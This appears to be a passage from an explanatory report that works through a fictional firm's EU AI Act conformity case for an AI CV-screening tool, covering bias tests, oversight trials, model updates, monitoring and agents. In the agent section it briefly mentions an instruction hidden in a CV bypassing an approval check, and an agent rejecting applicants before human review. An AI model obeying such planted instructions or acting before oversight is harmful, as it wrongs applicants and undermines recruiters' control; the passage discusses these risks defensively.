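Changing only the first name altered the recommendation in six of the 1,500 pairs, which puts an upper bound of about 0.8% on the rate of such changes. When Fernley deleted a passage that the tool had quoted, the score moved by at least five points in 440 of 500 CVs (88%). Deleting a random passage of the same length moved the score that much in only 60 (12%). The quoted passages therefore usually affect the score, though something the tool did not quote may affect it more.

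In the oversight trial, each of the 24 recruiters reviewed 50 recommendations, five of which Fernley had deliberately made wrong. Together they corrected 84 of the 120 planted errors (70%) and wrongly overturned 54 of the 1,080 correct recommendations (5%). They removed 54 of the 60 unsuitable applicants the tool had recommended, but reinstated only 30 of the 60 suitable applicants it had rejected.

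### Where the argument is weakest

The tool formally passes because Fernley set separate limits for sex and age but none for the two combined. The tool missed 14% of suitable women aged 50 or over, and the true rate could be as high as 20%. More data might not help, because if the true rate is 14%, Fernley would need to test more than 3,000 suitable older women to show that it is below 15%.

Fernley could argue that human oversight makes up for this. If recruiters accept half of the suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, the process would reject about 7% of suitable older women instead of 14%. But this relies on the part of the oversight trial in which the recruiters did worst. The trial also required them to look at every application, whereas a recruiter with 300 applications for one job may read only those the tool recommends, and then she will not catch any suitable applicants it rejected.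 Fernley's instructions for use can require recruiters to read the others too, but Fernley cannot make an employer pay for the time.

The accuracy claim also depends on the recruiters' judgments, and the first two recruiters disagreed about 420 of the 3,000 applications (14%). Some of the tool's apparent errors may therefore be matters of opinion, and it may sometimes be marked correct for repeating the recruiters' mistakes. Fernley also has no results by ethnic origin. Article 4a may allow it to collect data on ethnic origin to detect bias, but it would have to keep that data on its own computers and send Orrery only the CVs.

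Fernley should not sign the declaration of conformity yet. It could change the tool so that recruiters also see every applicant who scores between 50 and 59, mixed in with the recommended applicants and with no scores shown. It would then have to repeat the trial, this time with a limit for older women. For the rest of the example, suppose it does this, gets acceptable results and starts selling the tool in January 2028.

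### What critics say about assurance cases

The tool's trouble with older women illustrates the best-known objection to assurance cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011), an MIT safety engineer, argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a conclusion one already holds. She would rather engineers looked for ways the system could be unsafe. Fernley's staff wanted to sell their tool, and nobody had a reason to set a limit that it might fail.

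The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many of the hazards unresolved. The safety case made the aircraft look well analysed, which may have been worse than having no safety case.

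Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that focused on the main risks and that the aircraft's operators wrote. Another reply is to make doubts part of the argument. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein ask engineers to list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false or its evidence misleading, and to become more confident only as they eliminate them. Bloomfield and Rushby also make the search for defeaters central to their revised method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

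If Fernley had used this method, it might have written "unless the tool fails a combination of groups we have not tested" next to its bias claim. Someone would then have had to test those combinations or explain why not. The method still depends on people thinking of the right doubts, and Fernley's staff share many assumptions. Fernley should therefore pay someone who did not build the tool to spend a few days looking for flaws in the argument.

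These criticisms also apply to files without an assurance case. A provider can choose favourable tests and leave out its doubts in a 500-page collection of reports, where the omission would be harder to see.

### Orrery updates its model

In June 2028, Orrery announces that version 2 of its model will replace version 1 in six months. Fernley has to decide whether moving to version 2 would be a substantial modification and so require a new conformity assessment.

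Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Recital 128 uses a lower threshold, a change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists others, including a model update that materially changes accuracy and a change to how people oversee the system. By either standard, an unplanned change to the model that produces every score is a strong candidate for a substantial modification.

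Fernley's best chance of avoiding a new assessment is to have planned for the change. But Article 43(4), in the European Commission's online copy, exempts planned changes only for systems that "continue to learn" after sale, and Fernley's tool does not learn, because Orrery replaces the model. The definition in Article 3(23) excludes any foreseen or planned change, whether or not the system learns, so Fernley can reasonably rely on it, though with somewhat less certainty than the maker of a system that learns.

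A sentence such as "the model may change from time to time" should not count as a plan, or every provider could include one and never repeat an assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests that the accuracy a provider declares for a retrained system should describe its whole training recipe, because a measurement of one version does not describe the next. This suits a firm that trains its own models. Fernley does not know Orrery's recipe and cannot predict how version 2 will behave, but it can plan how to decide whether to accept that version.

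Suppose the original file contains such a plan, which says that Fernley will repeat named tests, apply the same limits and switch to the new version only if it passes them all. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, US guidance on planned changes to medical devices likewise recommends that a manufacturer record, but not make, a change that fails its criteria.

When Fernley runs the tests with version 2, the tool misses 63 of the 900 suitable applicants (7%) instead of 84. But changing the first name now alters the recommendation in 24 of the 1,500 pairs (1.6%). That is over the limit of 1%, so under its plan Fernley cannot switch.

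The engineers then remove first names from the CVs before sending them to the model. This makes the two CVs in each pair identical, so the old test can no longer detect anything. Fernley needs a new test that changes other clues, such as membership of a women's football club. Since the original plan covered neither the removal of names nor the new test, the cautious choice is to treat the modified system as a new one.

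A new assessment is less of a burden for Fernley than for a company that needs a notified body. Fernley has to update the file, repeat its own checks and sign a new declaration, and it would need to run most of the tests anyway.

### Which evidence survives

Whether old evidence still applies to an updated tool depends partly on whether the tool is still the same system. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) uses the philosophy of artefacts to argue that an AI system remains the same over time if three things don't change: its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements that define when it works properly) and its "trustworthiness level" (how well it meets them).

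One of Ferrario's examples is a hospital system that triages emergency patients. During an outbreak, its provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, while many doctors think it needs a new assessment. Unless the provider had determined those changes in advance, the doctors are probably right by Ferrario's criteria, because the new constraints and explanations altered the system's profile.

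When Fernley switches to version 2, the function stays the same, and so do the metrics and limits, but the measured level changes. Under Ferrario's checklist for comparing two systems, compliance evidence does not carry over if any of these three differs. The rule is sensible for test results but too strict for the rest of the file. Fernley also can't use it to decide in advance which tests to skip, because it has to run them to find out that the level has changed.

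Ferrario also proposes combining accuracy, fairness and other qualities into one overall level, so that a temporary decline in one need not trigger a new assessment if the others remain high. This would avoid reassessments over trivial changes, but in Fernley's case better accuracy could hide the greater sensitivity to names. The Act requires a system to meet each requirement, so a provider should not let a good result under Article 15 make up for discrimination. Ferrario does want providers to declare and justify the weight they give each quality, which would at least let an authority see the trade-off.

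| Evidence | After the change to version 2 |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose and list of risks | Keep, but add risks that the new model brings |
| Test applications and recruiters' judgements | Reuse if Orrery has not trained on them and Fernley has not tuned the tool to them |
| Accuracy, results by group and effect of names | Repeat in full |
| Effect of removing quoted passages | Repeat, since a new model may choose its quotations differently |
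| Oversight trial | Repeat with fewer recruiters, using errors that version 2 really makes |
| Tests of logging and of the override button | Keep if the code has not changed, after a quick check |
| Information about the model from Orrery | Replace |

The oversight trial is the hardest to classify. The recruiters and their screen are the same, so some of what Fernley learned about them still holds. But a model that writes more persuasive reasons could make its errors harder to notice. Planting as few as 60 new errors would show whether the recruiters' correction rate had fallen sharply, but not whether it had fallen by a few percentage points.

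An employer that buys the tool and adapts it to rank lorry drivers changes the purpose that Fernley assessed, and may itself become the provider of a new system.

### Monitoring the tool after sale

Fernley would have missed the problem if Orrery had changed the model without notice. A firm that holds the weights can use a cryptographic hash to confirm that nobody has altered them, but Fernley has only a version name. It could send the same 200 applications to the model every night and compare the scores. If more scores changed than the normal variation between runs could explain, Fernley would stop the tool and ask Orrery what happened.

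Those 200 applications would not reveal a change in the people who apply, so Fernley also needs data from customers. In the test, 84 of the 1,974 applicants the tool turned down were suitable (4.3%). Each month, recruiters could read a random 200 of the applications the tool has turned down, without seeing the scores. If the share is the same in practice, they will find about eight or nine suitable applicants. Fernley could investigate whenever they find 15 or more. That threshold would cause a false alarm in fewer than 3% of months, and would detect a doubling of the share about three times in four.

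Under the amended Article 72, the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so Fernley must write it before the first sale. The Commission has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for tools like Fernley's. An earlier provision called for a binding template, but the European Union dropped it to give providers more flexibility.

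Monitoring can also show that the original argument was wrong. If customers' logs show that recruiters never open the applications the tool has rejected, the assumption behind the oversight claim is false, even though neither the tool nor the model has changed. Fernley would then have to correct the tool or its instructions, and reconsider whether the tool complies.

### If the tool becomes an agent

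Suppose Fernley now lets the tool chat with applicants, book interviews and send rejections by email. The tool would become an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists these actions among those typical of recruitment agents, which it classes as high-risk. The Act has no separate category for agents, so Fernley's duties would stay the same, but its evidence would no longer be enough.

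The earlier tests measured single scores, whereas an agent can go wrong at any step. If it takes ten steps for each applicant and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all ten right in only about 90% of cases. Oversight changes too, because the agent could send a rejection before a recruiter can intervene. The simplest safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent can send a rejection. Fernley should enforce this in ordinary software outside the model, so that an instruction hidden in a CV cannot bypass the check.

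An agent that remembers earlier cases may also change its behaviour without an update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

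One way to limit drift is to freeze the model and let the agent change only the software around it, once each change has passed a test. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies this idea to credit decisions. Its design identifies the model behind each decision by a hash, but the simulation did not test this because it contained no model. The benchmark also had no data on protected characteristics, so the results don't show whether such an agent would remain fair.

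Instead of using Fernley, an employer could tell a general-purpose agent to read its applications and pick the best ten. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The employer would then be responsible for the whole conformity assessment, probably without realising it, and would have none of Fernley's tests.
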